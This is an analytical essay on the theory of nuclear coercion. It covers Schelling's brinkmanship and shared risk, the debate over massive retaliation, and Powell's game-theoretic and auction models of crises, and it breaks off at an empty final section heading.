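# Nuclear coercion without nuclear use: why the threat can pay when carrying it out would not

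## The problem: a threat that would destroy the state that carried it out

Nuclear coercion means trying to get another state to do what one wants by threatening it with nuclear harm. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, but governments have threatened to, openly or by hints, in disputes from Korea and Berlin to Ukraine. Many of these threats target opponents that also have nuclear weapons, so a state that carried one out would probably lose its own cities in return. A government that wants its country to survive therefore seems to have no reason to carry out such a threat, and an opponent who knows this seems to have no reason to give way. Strategists have argued since the 1950s that the threat can still be worth making because it may settle the dispute before anyone has to act on it.

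### Coercion, deterrence and compellence

Much of the vocabulary comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), separates coercion from brute force. An army that overruns a province takes it whether or not the other side agrees. Coercion depends on the victim choosing to give something up, or leave something alone, because he expects to be worse off otherwise. He therefore has to know what the coercer wants and believe that complying will spare him, since he has no reason to obey if he expects the same harm either way. The threat of violence may then be enough without any violence being carried out. Schelling writes that "successful threats are those that do not have to be carried out", and observes that violence made the Danes submit in the Second World War even though Denmark was almost unharmed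 by European standards.

Coercion can take the form of deterrence or compellence. Deterrence uses a threat to stop another state from doing something it has not yet done. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, uses a threat to make another state do something, or stop or undo what it is already doing. Schelling illustrates the difference with cars in *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter. A driver who parks across a road deters others from driving through. He can sit there indefinitely, and whoever comes along decides whether to collide. A driver who threatens to ram the parked car to clear the road must go so fast that he can no longer stop and only the other driver can prevent the crash. A state that wants to compel another has to move first and set a deadline. It also has to make clear how far the other side must go, because "go back", unlike "stop where you are", leaves the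 distance open, and that it will not make a second demand once the first is met.

Some scholars use "coercion" to mean only compellence. Sechser, in *Militarized Compellent Threats*, follows Schelling in using it for both compellence and deterrence, since a deterrent threat also pushes a state into a course it would rather avoid. This report uses the word in the same way.

Either kind of threat needs credibility, which is how likely the target thinks it is that the threatened harm will follow if it defies the threat. A government can therefore bluff successfully, or be sincere and not be believed. Schelling calls it a paradox of deterrence that the harm a threat would do to the threatener "need not make a critical difference" if the target believes the threat. People stop trucks, for example, by stepping out in front of them. The harm to the threatener matters because it gives the target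 a reason to doubt the threat.

### When victory stopped protecting the cities

For most of military history, a government had to defeat an enemy's army before it could hurt the enemy's population. The political scientist Robert Powell, whose *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990) put these arguments into mathematical form, distinguishes the power to defend from the power to punish. The power to defend is the ability to keep an enemy from taking or destroying what one values, and the power to punish is the ability to make the enemy suffer. During that period the two usually went together, because the side that won on the battlefield protected its own towns and could do largely as it liked with the loser's.

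Once bombers, and then missiles, could carry nuclear weapons, a country no longer had to defeat an enemy's army before destroying its cities. A country can now rout an enemy's army and still lose its own cities to the beaten side an hour later. Building more weapons does not solve this problem. As Schelling puts it, "Opposing strengths may cancel each other, pain and grief do not," so each side can still punish the other and neither can defend itself.

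That holds only if the weapons can survive a surprise attack. A state has a second-strike capability if it can inflict unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack. Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which both sides have a secure second-strike capability. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued that deterrence does not follow automatically once both sides can deliver nuclear weapons. He called the requirements stringent, because a force that an enemy can destroy on the ground deters nobody and may tempt the enemy to attack it.

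Retaliation also does nothing for the side that inflicts it, so threatening it can help only before an attack. The United States threatened to destroy Soviet society if the Soviet Union launched a surprise attack. Schelling remarks that a hundred million deaths would be appalling as sheer damage but useless in stopping the attack that provoked them.

Few people doubt that a country would strike back after a nuclear attack on its own soil. Vengeance is motive enough, as Joshua Pollack points out in *Thomas Schelling* (2017), an essay on the blog Arms Control Wonk. A threat to use nuclear weapons first, in reply to a conventional attack, is much harder to believe. It is harder still if the attack is small and falls on something of secondary importance, because the state would then be choosing between a limited loss and its own ruin.

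Extended deterrence, a threat made on an ally's behalf, was the central case for the United States because most of what it wanted to protect lay abroad. Schelling wrote that no one doubts American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether the United States would launch its missiles if Russia attacked France. Defense Priorities, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, makes the same point about today's alliances, arguing that a guarantor's promise to risk annihilation for an ally is hard to believe, and harder still the less the ally's fate matters to the guarantor. Pollack thinks it only a modest exaggeration to say that the classic American writing on deterrence, from the late 1950s and early 1960s, was entirely about defending West Berlin, a Western outpost deep inside East Germany that no Western army could have held.

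### Massive retaliation and its critics

American policy in the early 1950s relied on this kind of threat. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's Secretary of State, explained why in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, a speech to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York on January 12, 1954. He argued that meeting every Communist attack where it came, as in Korea, meant being ready to fight in the Arctic and the tropics, on land and at sea, with old weapons and new. Security already cost more than $50 billion a year, and the projected deficit for 1954 was $11 billion. The administration had therefore decided to depend mainly on a great capacity to retaliate instantly, "by means and at places of our choosing". Dulles compared this to a town that relies on locks and a good police force instead of an armed guard in every house. He credited the approach with helping to stop the fighting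 in Korea, which he said ended because the enemy faced the possibility that the war would spread beyond the limits it had chosen.

The policy became known as massive retaliation, and the argument over it began at once. Dulles spent weeks qualifying the speech. According to *Time* magazine's *Strategy*, he told reporters he had never said the United States *would* retaliate instantly, only that it must be able to. Eisenhower also handled crises more flexibly than the slogan suggested. But critics objected to the logic of the threat itself, and softer wording did not answer their objections.

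Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, raised the main objections that March in *Observations on Massive Retaliation*. He argued that atomic retaliation deters reliably only while the retaliating power has a monopoly of the weapon, or at least a vast superiority in it, because otherwise the other side can retaliate in turn. Morgenthau granted that no sane government would start a local war if it knew its cities would be reduced to rubble for it, but he could easily imagine a Soviet government that thought some move in Central Europe vital enough to run the risk. He also objected to the administration's cuts in conventional forces, which included three Army divisions and 100,000 naval personnel. Without the means to resist small aggressions locally, the administration would have to either do nothing or use atomic bombs. Morgenthau suspected that the motive was thrift.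 He counted at least fifteen references to cost in a speech of about 3,500 words.

In 1954 his question about counter-retaliation was partly about the future, because the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 but still had only a limited ability to reach American cities. The question became urgent as the Soviet Union acquired a hydrogen bomb by 1955 and tested an intercontinental missile in 1957. Dulles himself changed his position. In a 1957 article he hoped that stronger local forces, armed with short-range nuclear weapons, would leave an aggressor to choose between failing and starting a nuclear war himself. Schelling approved of the change because it left the dreadful decision to the other side. Kennedy, facing a new Soviet ultimatum over Berlin in the summer of 1961, built up conventional forces in Europe in order "to have a wider choice than humiliation or all-out nuclear action"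 (quoted in American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence*). He also renewed the nuclear guarantee to the city. More troops could delay the West's choice between yielding and nuclear war, but they could not remove it in a place as exposed as West Berlin.

### The threat as a game

Powell reduces the dispute to a game with two moves. A challenger decides whether to act against something the defender values. If it does, the defender either yields or launches a massive nuclear attack. In an example where the interest is vital, the defender's payoff is 0 under the status quo and −8 if it yields. Only its payoff from attacking changes over time, depending on how the challenger can retaliate.

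| Defender's position | No challenge | Defender yields | Defender attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly invulnerable | 0 | −8 | −3 |
| Vulnerable to retaliation | 0 | −8 | −10 |

The challenger would most like to take the prize unopposed. If it can't, it would rather leave things as they are than suffer the attack.

A challenged defender that would lose 3 by attacking and 8 by yielding will attack. Its threat is therefore credible, and the challenger, which can make the same comparison, holds back. Massive retaliation assumed roughly this situation. But credibility also depends on the size of the stake. If the defender would lose only 2 by yielding, it would yield, and its threat would not be credible even though it was almost safe. A threat to answer every minor encroachment with nuclear war was therefore doubtful even before the Soviet Union could hit back.

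When attacking means a loss of 10, a challenged defender loses less by giving way. The challenger knows this and goes ahead with the challenge, so the threat no longer works, even though the interest is as vital as before and the arsenal as destructive.

Game theory has a precise way of saying what is wrong with the threat in this second case, and it took two steps to find it. The first is the Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. A strategy in this sense is a complete plan, covering what a player would do in every situation that might arise. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing its own plan while the others keep to theirs. Take the pair of plans "hold back" for the challenger and "attack if challenged" for the vulnerable defender. The challenger cannot gain by switching, since a move would bring the attack. Nor can the defender,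 because no challenge comes, and so its loss is zero whatever it had planned to do. The empty threat passes. It passes because the plan never meets a situation in which the defender would have to act on it. (The game has another equilibrium, in which the challenger moves and the defender yields.)

The German economist Reinhard Selten supplied the second step in 1965. A subgame is whatever remains of a game from some decision onward, and a set of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In his *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which went to Nash, Selten and John Harsanyi, Karl-Göran Mäler explained that some equilibria rest on threats that are "often empty", because a player would not want to carry them out if the occasion arose, and that Selten's test removes these equilibria. In this game, once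 the challenger has challenged, the defender loses 10 by attacking and 8 by yielding, so attacking is no longer its best choice. The only subgame perfect equilibrium is therefore for the challenger to challenge and the defender to yield.

This demanding test assumes that both sides know the costs, that the defender can still choose at the last moment, and that the defender's only nuclear option is a deliberate, all-out attack. Schelling replaces that attack with a shared risk of a war that neither side decides on, and other strategists would replace the attack with limited nuclear strikes.

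Powell's numbers also show why a reply is worth looking for. Suppose that without a threat the challenger would certainly move and the vulnerable defender would yield, losing 8. Now suppose the defender could somehow bind itself to attack if challenged, which would mean losing 10. If this threat has an even chance of deterring the challenger, the defender's expected loss is half of 10, or 5. Making the threat is better than doing nothing whenever its chance of success is above one in five. But once the challenge has come, attacking is worse than yielding by 2, however likely the threat had been to succeed.

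The figure of one in five depends on war being only a little worse than surrender. If nuclear war is instead a loss of 1,000, the binding threat has to succeed more than 99.2 percent of the time to be worth making. A bluff risks less, since a defender that means to yield if challenged loses only the 8 and some reputation, but it works only on an opponent who cannot see through it.

The value of making a threat depends on how the target responds, but the target has already responded by the time the state must decide whether to carry it out. A threat can therefore be worth making even when carrying it out would harm the state that made it. Strategists dispute whether a state can convince an opponent that it would do something both of them know it would regret, and how great a risk of nuclear war it must run to do so.

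## The argument from shared risk, and where the risk comes from

A government that would never choose a nuclear war may still be willing to run a small risk of one. Schelling based his answer to the credibility problem on this difference. A state can threaten to do something that might lead to war, instead of threatening an attack, and leave its opponent to decide whether the prize is worth the danger. His critics have mostly asked where that danger could come from if both governments keep control of their weapons.

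### Scaling a threat down

Any threat may fail, because the threatener may have misjudged what the other side wants, may not get the message across in time, or may face an opponent who has already committed to going ahead. Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that this possibility gives the threatener a reason to want a smaller punishment. If a threat always worked, its size would not matter, because nobody would ever have to carry it out. All-out nuclear war cannot be scaled down, but the threatener can threaten a chance of it, and a one-in-ten chance counts, for purposes of calculation, as a tenth of the punishment.

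Suppose a target gains 10 if it defies a threat and no war follows, loses 190 if war does follow, and gets 0 if it complies. If defiance brings war with probability *q*, the target's expected payoff from defying is 10(1 − *q*) − 190*q*, which is negative when *q* is greater than 10/(10 + 190), or 5 percent. A target with these payoffs will therefore comply at any risk above 5 percent, provided it understands the threat and is able to comply.

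The threatener would lose 10 by giving way and 190 in a war, and it is certain the target will defy it if it makes no threat. If it threatens a 6 percent risk of war and the target still defies it, the threatener has a 94 percent chance of losing 10 and a 6 percent chance of losing 190, for an expected loss of 20.8. If the target complies, the threatener loses nothing. Making the threat is therefore better than giving way as long as the chance of defiance is below 10/20.8, or about 48 percent. For a threat of certain war, the limit is 10/190, or about 5 percent.

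| Chance of war if the target defies | Threatener's expected loss if the target defies | Threat is worth making if defiance is less likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 20.8 | 48% |
| 20% | 46 | 22% |
| 50% | 100 | 10% |
| 100% | 190 | 5% |

All four threats are enough to deter this target, and the larger ones only make failure worse, so the best threat in the model is the smallest one that works. Schelling admits that this depends on the special assumption that the size of the threat does not affect the chance of failure. It is as if some burglars steal for money and stop at a modest risk of prison, while the rest steal for fun and continue whatever the risk. If opponents instead differ by degrees in how much they want the prize, a higher risk will deter more of them, and the threatener may do well to go above the minimum.

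The threatened disaster can also happen when the target was about to comply. Schelling imagines a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. He has to start carrying out this threat to make it, and the car may crash before the hitchhiker has understood. In the example above, suppose that half of the 6 percent risk falls in the interval before the target can comply. Then even a threat the target would obey carries an expected loss of 3 percent of 190, or 5.7, for the threatener, which is still less than the 10 it would lose by giving way. If the whole 6 percent falls in that interval, the expected loss is 11.4, and giving way would be better.

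Schelling's calculation assumes that the threatener has bound itself, so it doesn't explain why the target should believe the threat. But a risk differs from an attack because the target can still back down while the danger lasts. If running a risk *r* of war would make the target back down, the threatener accepts an expected loss of 190*r* to save 10, which is worthwhile whenever *r* is below 10/190, or 5.3 percent. A deliberate war would mean losing 190 to save 10, which could never be worthwhile, however the target responded. So a state can have good reason to create a small risk even after the challenge has come.

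With equal stakes there is little room for this, because only a risk between 5 and 5.3 percent would both move the target and be worth running for the threatener. A threatener that stood to lose 20 by yielding would accept a risk of up to 10.5 percent. A state's resolve is the largest risk of disaster it would accept in order to prevail, and in this kind of contest resolve plays the role that military strength plays in an ordinary war. The risks can also be far lower than 5 percent. If the target would lose 10,000 in a war instead of 190, a risk of about 0.1 percent would be enough to outweigh a gain of 10. The threatener, facing the same war, would become just as reluctant.

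### The rope and the die

Schelling argued that the uncertainty behind this kind of risk has to come from outside the threatener's control, so that the message becomes "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure". He called this the threat that leaves something to chance. A government can't create such a risk by saying that it may go to war, because it thereby admits that it can still choose not to, and the opponent will guess how a sane government would choose.

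The ideal threat of shared risk would be a small black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, with a probability of setting off total war that both sides know. The owner shows the opponent that the box will run until the opponent complies and that nobody can stop it before then. Such a device suits compellence, where the threatener has to make the first move. A person in a boat who says "Row, or I'll tip us both over" is unlikely to get the other person to row, but he may if he starts to rock the boat. The danger begins with the first spin, so a high probability would make the threat too dangerous to use. At 1 percent a week, a state that would lose 190 in a war has an expected loss of more than 10 by the sixth week. If it was only trying to save 10, it should have given way at the start.

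The best-known illustration of the idea is two climbers on one rope near the edge of a cliff. Neither can believably threaten to jump, because he would die too. If the edge is sharp and the ground firm, a climber can walk right up to it without frightening anyone. Schelling therefore describes the brink as a slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, on which neither the climbers nor the onlookers can tell exactly how great the danger is. In *Arms and Influence* he adds loose stones, gusts of wind and the climber's own dizziness. A climber who moves down this slope exposes both to a fall that neither wants, and his companion may give in to get him to come back up. Brinkmanship means putting pressure on an opponent by raising a shared risk of disaster.

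The same book describes a chess game that can end in disaster as well as in a win, loss or draw. Disaster leaves both players worse off than an ordinary defeat would. In one version, it follows automatically once one player's queen and the other's knight have both crossed the centre line. Good players never let this happen. Whoever crosses first keeps the other out, because the penalty works exactly like a rule against the second crossing.

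In another version the referee rolls a die when the two pieces are across, and only a one brings disaster. If both pieces are still there after the next move he rolls again. Now a player may sensibly send his queen across even though the opposing knight got there first, because he risks one chance in six of disaster and hopes that his opponent will retreat. If neither retreats, the danger adds up. The chance of disaster over four throws is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52 percent. But a player deciding whether to stay for one more turn faces only the next throw, at one in six, since the throws he has survived no longer count. Two players who would both have refused a single gamble at 52 percent can reach it this way, one throw at a time. (Theorists later modelled the contest as an auction in which the bids are risks.)

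### What takes the place of the die

A real crisis has no referee to introduce chance, so the chance of war has to come from something else. Schelling begins with how armed forces behave when tension rises. Each side puts its forces on alert and prepares to react quickly, partly for fear that the other will strike first. This makes it more likely that a false alarm, a mechanical failure, one officer's panic or a misreading of the enemy's intentions will lead to war. A government thinking of starting a crisis has to count this risk against doing so, even if it is certain that the other side would never deliberately choose war. A peaceful outcome does not prove that there was no danger.

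Limited war is another source of shared risk. Besides inflicting losses of men, money and territory on the enemy, it raises the chance of a much larger war that neither side can be sure of preventing. In the 1950s strategists often described Western troops in Europe as a trip wire that either would or would not set off general war. Schelling instead pictures a series of wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of an explosion rising as the attacker crosses each one. On this view an army that expects to lose may still deter, because fighting it risks a larger war. Schelling even suggests that the side in danger of losing a limited war should not try to eliminate the risk of all-out war.

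Threatening a risk of war also leaves a way out if the threatener has misjudged the opponent. The attack may have gone too far to stop, or may come from an ally that the opponent cannot restrain. A state that threatened certain war must then fight or lose its credibility, but one that threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war can carry out its threat in full and still have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding war. Schelling thought something like this had happened in Lebanon in 1958. He believed that sending American troops there succeeded because it was risky and because the Communist side could lessen the risk by how it responded. He gives no evidence of what Soviet leaders thought.

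He also considered how governments make decisions. A decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, whether the staff have finished a particular study, or which adviser argues most forcefully. An officer with delegated authority may make part of the decision, and will not necessarily choose as the president would have. Secrecy limits how far anyone can prepare. A government therefore does not have a firm plan for every contingency and cannot fully predict what it will do, so its opponent can't either.

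### Powell's objection

Powell's two-move game showed why a deliberate attack is not credible once the other side can retaliate, and he asked whether letting events get out of control changes this. In his argument, events can be out of control in two senses. In the weaker sense, no single government can settle the outcome, because it also depends on what the opponent does and how events turn out, but each step towards war is still somebody's decision. In the stronger sense, war can start without the leaders on either side deciding to start it. The autonomous risk is the chance of war starting in this second way.

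Only the stronger sense solves the problem. Suppose two warships collide in a crisis and sailors drown. The leaders on both sides are angry and alarmed, and have to decide what to do. Each side still has a secure second-strike force, so launching still means ruin. An opponent who thinks ahead will see that the collision gives nobody a reason to launch, and that ten collisions would not either. Powell wrote in 1985 that Schelling's threat "also relies on a particular irrational act", as Pauly and McDermott quote him, and that the act was so implausible that it left nothing to chance. Most of the mishaps people have in mind when they speak of a crisis getting out of hand only present a leader with another choice, so an accident can solve the problem only if it is of the narrow kind that brings on the war directly.

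If striking first brought an advantage, fear of being attacked could give a leader a rational motive to launch. Each side might then attack because it expects the other to do so for the same reason. Schelling tested whether such fears reinforce each other. In his example, each side gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it attacks first, −0.5 if the other side does, and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has a known chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally. If that chance is 20 percent for both, mutual restraint is worth 0.64 to each, while planning an attack on a side that means to hold back is worth only 0.4. Both therefore hold back, and fear does not add to the original risk. If the chance is 80 percent, restraint is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

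With these payoffs the change comes at 50 percent. If the attacker gained only 0.1 from a first strike and the victim lost only 0.1, the change would not come until 90 percent. A secure second-strike force reduces the gain from a surprise attack, and so raises the point at which fear alone would make a rational government attack. Mutual assured destruction therefore removes both the most rational route by which a crisis might become a war and the reason for starting a war deliberately. Powell's objection is strongest between states whose forces are secure, and weaker where a leader fears losing his weapons if he waits.

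### Leaders who keep the choice

The political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, writing in *International Security* in the winter of 2022/23, agree with Powell that it would be irrational to launch against an opponent who can retaliate in full. But they argue that people under extreme stress do irrational things, and that both sides in a crisis know this about each other and, to some extent, about themselves. They can therefore explain why a crisis is frightening without assuming that the decision is out of leaders' hands. In their account, a leader who still has the choice is himself a source of the danger, and chance enters through accidents, weak self-control and poor control of other people.

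Pauly and McDermott's view of accidents is close to Powell's. Leaders can make mishaps more likely, for example by mobilising more forces, raising alert levels or letting pilots fly close to the enemy. But somebody still has to decide how to respond, and even the accidental explosion of a nuclear weapon would not become a nuclear war without a nuclear reply. They therefore replace Schelling's smooth slope with a cliff that has ledges. A climber who slips is likely to land on the next ledge down, perhaps hurt, and can then climb back or go further down. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 and an American cruiser shot down an Iranian one in 1988, both at times of high tension. Several hundred people died each time, but no general war followed.

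Their argument depends mostly on weak self-control. Experiments by other psychologists found that anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them cautious. People also want revenge on those who have hurt them, even when it does them no good. Officials have sometimes tried to exploit this. In January 1991 James Baker, the American Secretary of State, warned Iraq's foreign minister that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons "the American people would demand vengeance". Such a threat relies on what an injured country would want to do, which a calculation of interests made beforehand may predict poorly.

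Someone else may escalate because leaders cannot fully control others. A subordinate can ignore orders, as Sir Arthur Harris did in the autumn of 1944 when he kept bombing German cities after the head of the Royal Air Force had told him to concentrate on oil and transport. Leaders cannot control the opponent either. A state fighting a limited war may keep perfect discipline over its own forces and still cross a line it did not know its enemy had drawn.

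Pauly and McDermott overstate how far Schelling left people out. His list of ways a war might start includes panic, madness, mischief and misreading the enemy, and they take most of the headings for their own scheme from it. The climber in his analogy can get dizzy. But he did not ask when a leader is likely to panic or lash out. He treated human error as a source of random risk, much like a faulty radar, whereas Pauly and McDermott try to connect it with particular emotions and kinds of leader.

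As a reply to Powell, Pauly and McDermott's argument makes the possibility of an angry launch a question of fact rather than logic. Every player in Powell's game takes the better payoff at each move, so an angry launch cannot occur. If a real leader might launch in anger once in a thousand such crises, the threat gives the opponent a reason to back down, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of a sufficiently terrible war can outweigh a modest prize. But nobody knows whether the figure is one in a thousand or one in a million. Pauly and McDermott's evidence comes mainly from laboratory studies and from episodes in wars where the decision did not mean national destruction. Peter Katzenstein and Lucia Seybert, whom they cite, object that Schelling confuses risk, which can be assigned a probability, with uncertainty, which cannot. Two governments that cannot measure the danger may well disagree about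 its size, so a step that terrifies one may put no pressure on the other.

The target must also notice the danger and believe in it. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, a published roundtable on the article, Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023) debated whether it would. Joshua Rovner points to Robert Jervis's finding that leaders tend to overestimate how united and disciplined their adversaries are. A leader with this bias will assume that the enemy's actions are deliberate, and will find it hard to imagine the enemy losing control of its most important weapons. Rovner adds that a state which hints at accidents because it is unwilling to make a plain threat may simply look irresolute. If he is right, the emotions and biases of a crisis could make war more likely without making anybody more willing to concede. In their reply, Pauly and McDermott agree in principle but think the net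 effect is still unclear. That seems a fair summary of current knowledge, and it means their theory explains why crises are dangerous better than it explains why the danger would help one side.

### Do wars begin by accident?

Much of the confidence that great powers can stumble into war came from one case, the crisis of July 1914. In the usual account, once mobilisation timetables and military plans were under way, statesmen who did not want a general war could no longer stop it. The historian Marc Trachtenberg attacked this account in a 1990/91 article, which Hymans and colleagues take up again. He found remarkably little evidence that events had moved out of control. In his reading, the German Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was not set on war but gave up trying to prevent it after weeks of strain. Trachtenberg called this an abdication of control rather than a loss of it. He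 thought the distinction mattered for the future because politicians who can blame a war on impersonal forces have less reason to be careful.

Jack Levy and Thomas Christensen argued with Trachtenberg over inadvertence and mobilisation in the same journal in 1991, and the origins of the war remain contested. Even if Trachtenberg is right about Bethmann, some of the danger Schelling described remains, because a leader who is tired of holding back a war may let it happen when he could still stop it, and his opponents cannot count on him to stop it. But war could then no longer be comfortably treated as a matter of chance. The case is also weak evidence about nuclear crises, whichever side it is used to support, because Bethmann could still hope that Germany would win.

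Mishaps between nuclear powers have so far left governments room to choose how to respond. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gave a pilot "buzzing" another aircraft as the purest real example he knew of a threat that leaves something to chance. In March 2023 Russian pilots brought down an American drone over the Black Sea when a manoeuvre of that kind went wrong, and neither government responded with force. No one was aboard the drone, so this was a mild test. Rovner notes more broadly that almost eight decades had passed without a nuclear war. Leaders who were aggressive with conventional weapons became cautious when they could have used nuclear ones, and he suspects the reason was fear of the weapons themselves.

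The absence of nuclear war is good evidence against a very high average risk, but almost no evidence against a low one. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5 percent in every year after the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, the world would have had only about a 2 percent chance of reaching 2023 without one. If it had been 1 percent a year, the chance would have been about 48 percent. The absence of war is also weak evidence about the risk in the worst weeks of the worst crises, such as the one over Cuba in 1962, when the danger may have been many times the average.

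### Risk on purpose and risk as a side effect

A government may raise the risk of war to make its opponent feel the danger. It may also accept the risk in order to do something else, such as dispersing bombers so that they survive an attack, or sending troops to defend an ally. Schelling allows for both, and notes that a government may make the second kind of threat without realising it.

Raising the risk on purpose is hard for a leader, because it means wanting less control over events just when the stakes are highest. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann speak of a "brinkmanship myth", and Hymans and colleagues report that such sceptics argue leaders in a crisis usually try to keep control. At least one leader, President Kennedy, did put the idea in writing, in a letter quoted by Pauly and McDermott. In October 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, he instructed NATO's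 supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, on what to do if the Soviet Union cut off access to the city. Kennedy thought the nuclear deterrent would not be credible unless the Soviets saw that NATO was ready to fight at a lower level and so came to realise "the great risks of escalation to nuclear war". The options included air operations meant to make those risks visible, and Kennedy acknowledged that the allies would only partly control the timing and scale of any nuclear use. NATO never had to carry out this contingency plan.

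An opponent will find the side effect easier to believe in. He only has to think that the other government will protect its forces or its ally, which it plainly wants to do, not that it will gamble with its own survival. But such a risk is harder to use for coercion. The target has a reason to comply only if compliance will reduce the danger, and a state that would keep its forces on alert anyway is not offering that. Marika Landau-Wells, another contributor to the roundtable, similarly argues that the danger of a faulty system launching a missile by mistake is irrelevant to coercion if it exists with or without a threat. A risk can influence the target only to the extent that it rises when the target defies the threatener and falls when the target gives way.

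The two cases are also hard to tell apart afterwards. As Schelling observed, a government does not advertise that it might blunder into disaster, and one fighting a limited war will not say that the risk of a larger one was part of the war's appeal. The lack of a plan to create danger in the archives is therefore weak evidence that nobody thought danger could be useful. A risky deployment does not prove that anybody meant it as a threat, and an opponent who backed down may have feared an accident, a deliberate attack or simply defeat in a conventional battle.

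## Mathematical models of crises: who backs down, and at what risk

In Schelling's example, a target that could gain 10 by defying a threat and lose 190 in a war complies once the chance of war passes 5 percent. The economist Daniel Ellsberg had used the same kind of threshold, the critical risk, in a March 1959 lecture. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the printed version of the lecture, describes a game in which the victim of a threat can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the resistance or punish it.

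The victim's critical risk is the chance of punishment at which resisting and complying are equally good for him. In Schelling's example complying costs nothing. If it cost the victim 10, his critical risk would be 10 percent, because resisting would then give him a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 percent chance of losing 190, which is worth −10 on average, the same as complying. The threatener can try to raise the victim's estimate of the danger above the critical risk, or lower the critical risk by asking for less. If complying cost only 2, the critical risk would be 6 percent. Ellsberg warned that payoffs and risks are both subjective, so he thought successful blackmail was an art rather than a matter of logic.

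### Resolve on both sides

In a crisis between two nuclear powers, each side makes threats and faces them. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, derives the resolve of each from a threshold of this kind. A state gets *w* if it prevails, loses *s* if it submits and loses *d* if the crisis ends in a nuclear exchange. If running a risk *r* were certain to make the other side give up, the state's expected payoff would be *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*. That is at least as good as submitting when

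*w*(1 − *r*) − *dr* ≥ −*s*, or *r* ≤ (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*).

The largest risk that meets the condition is the state's resolve, *R* = (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*). With *w* = 10, *s* = 10 and *d* = 190, *R* is 20/200, or 10 percent.

If submitting meant a loss of 30 instead of 10, resolve would double to 20 percent. If only the loss from a nuclear exchange changed, from 190 to 1,990, resolve would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. Powell uses this to explain why the arsenals of two states that can destroy each other do not simply cancel out. One state may accept more danger than the other because it cares more about the dispute.

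### A crisis as an auction

In Powell's simplest model, the cumulative risk of disaster grows for as long as both states hold on. Each state decides only when to quit, and therefore how much risk it will accept. If one would accept up to 4 percent and the other up to 7, the first backs down when the risk reaches 4 percent, unless disaster comes first. The other state then gets its way, but both have run a 4 percent risk.

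Powell compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which both the winner and the loser pay the lower bid. Each state's bid is the most risk it will run before backing down, so both states run the risk that the less willing one would accept.

Under these rules, no crisis occurs if both governments know which of them is more resolute. Suppose one has a resolve of 10 percent and the other 15, and both know which is higher. The less resolute state cannot win, because its opponent will outlast it. Any bid would only expose it to danger, so it gives way at the start. This is the best result a nuclear threat can have, since the more resolute state gets what it wants and nobody runs any risk.

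A crisis therefore occurs only when two governments each think they may well be the more resolute. As it continues, each learns that the other is more determined than it had supposed. Each must keep weighing the chance that the other will quit against the risk of disaster. For the state in the example, winning is worth 20 more than submitting and disaster 180 less, so it should hold on only while the opponent is at least nine times as likely to quit in the next moment as the crisis is to end in disaster. In Powell's solution, the less determined opponents quit first, so these odds get worse the longer a crisis lasts.

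In Powell's main example, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. With these beliefs, his solution reduces to *r* = 1 − 2^(−*x*), where *r* is the risk at which a state quits and *x* is (*R*/(1 − *R*)) to the power 1.5. The table gives some values.

| Resolve | Risk at which the state quits | Average risk it runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
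| 10% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |

A state with 10 percent resolve would accept at most a 10 percent risk in a single gamble that made victory certain. In a crisis, holding on a little longer makes victory only a little more likely, so the state quits at 2.5 percent. Half of its possible opponents will have quit before then, so the average risk it runs is only about 1.5 percent. By the same formula, states with a resolve above 50 percent hold on even past their own resolve. This is possible because a state in the middle of a crisis weighs only the danger still to come, like the players in Schelling's chess game who ignore the throws they have survived.

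A 1.5 percent risk of nuclear war in each crisis is high, because 46 crises at that risk would bring an even chance of at least one nuclear exchange.

Powell calls his numbers only suggestive. They depend on the probability distribution he chose for each state's beliefs because it lets him write the bids as an explicit formula. The finding that a clear balance of resolve prevents crises is much more robust, because it requires only that both sides bear the risk of a crisis and that both know who would hold out longer.

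All of this also assumes a risk that rises by itself while the crisis lasts. In 1985 Powell objected that such a risk was hard to find between states with secure forces. By 2003 he credited later research by Bruce Blair, Scott Sagan and others, on accidents and the command of nuclear weapons, with doing much to fill that gap. The auction model describes how governments would respond to such a risk, but it is not evidence that the risk exists.

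### When the less resolute state wins

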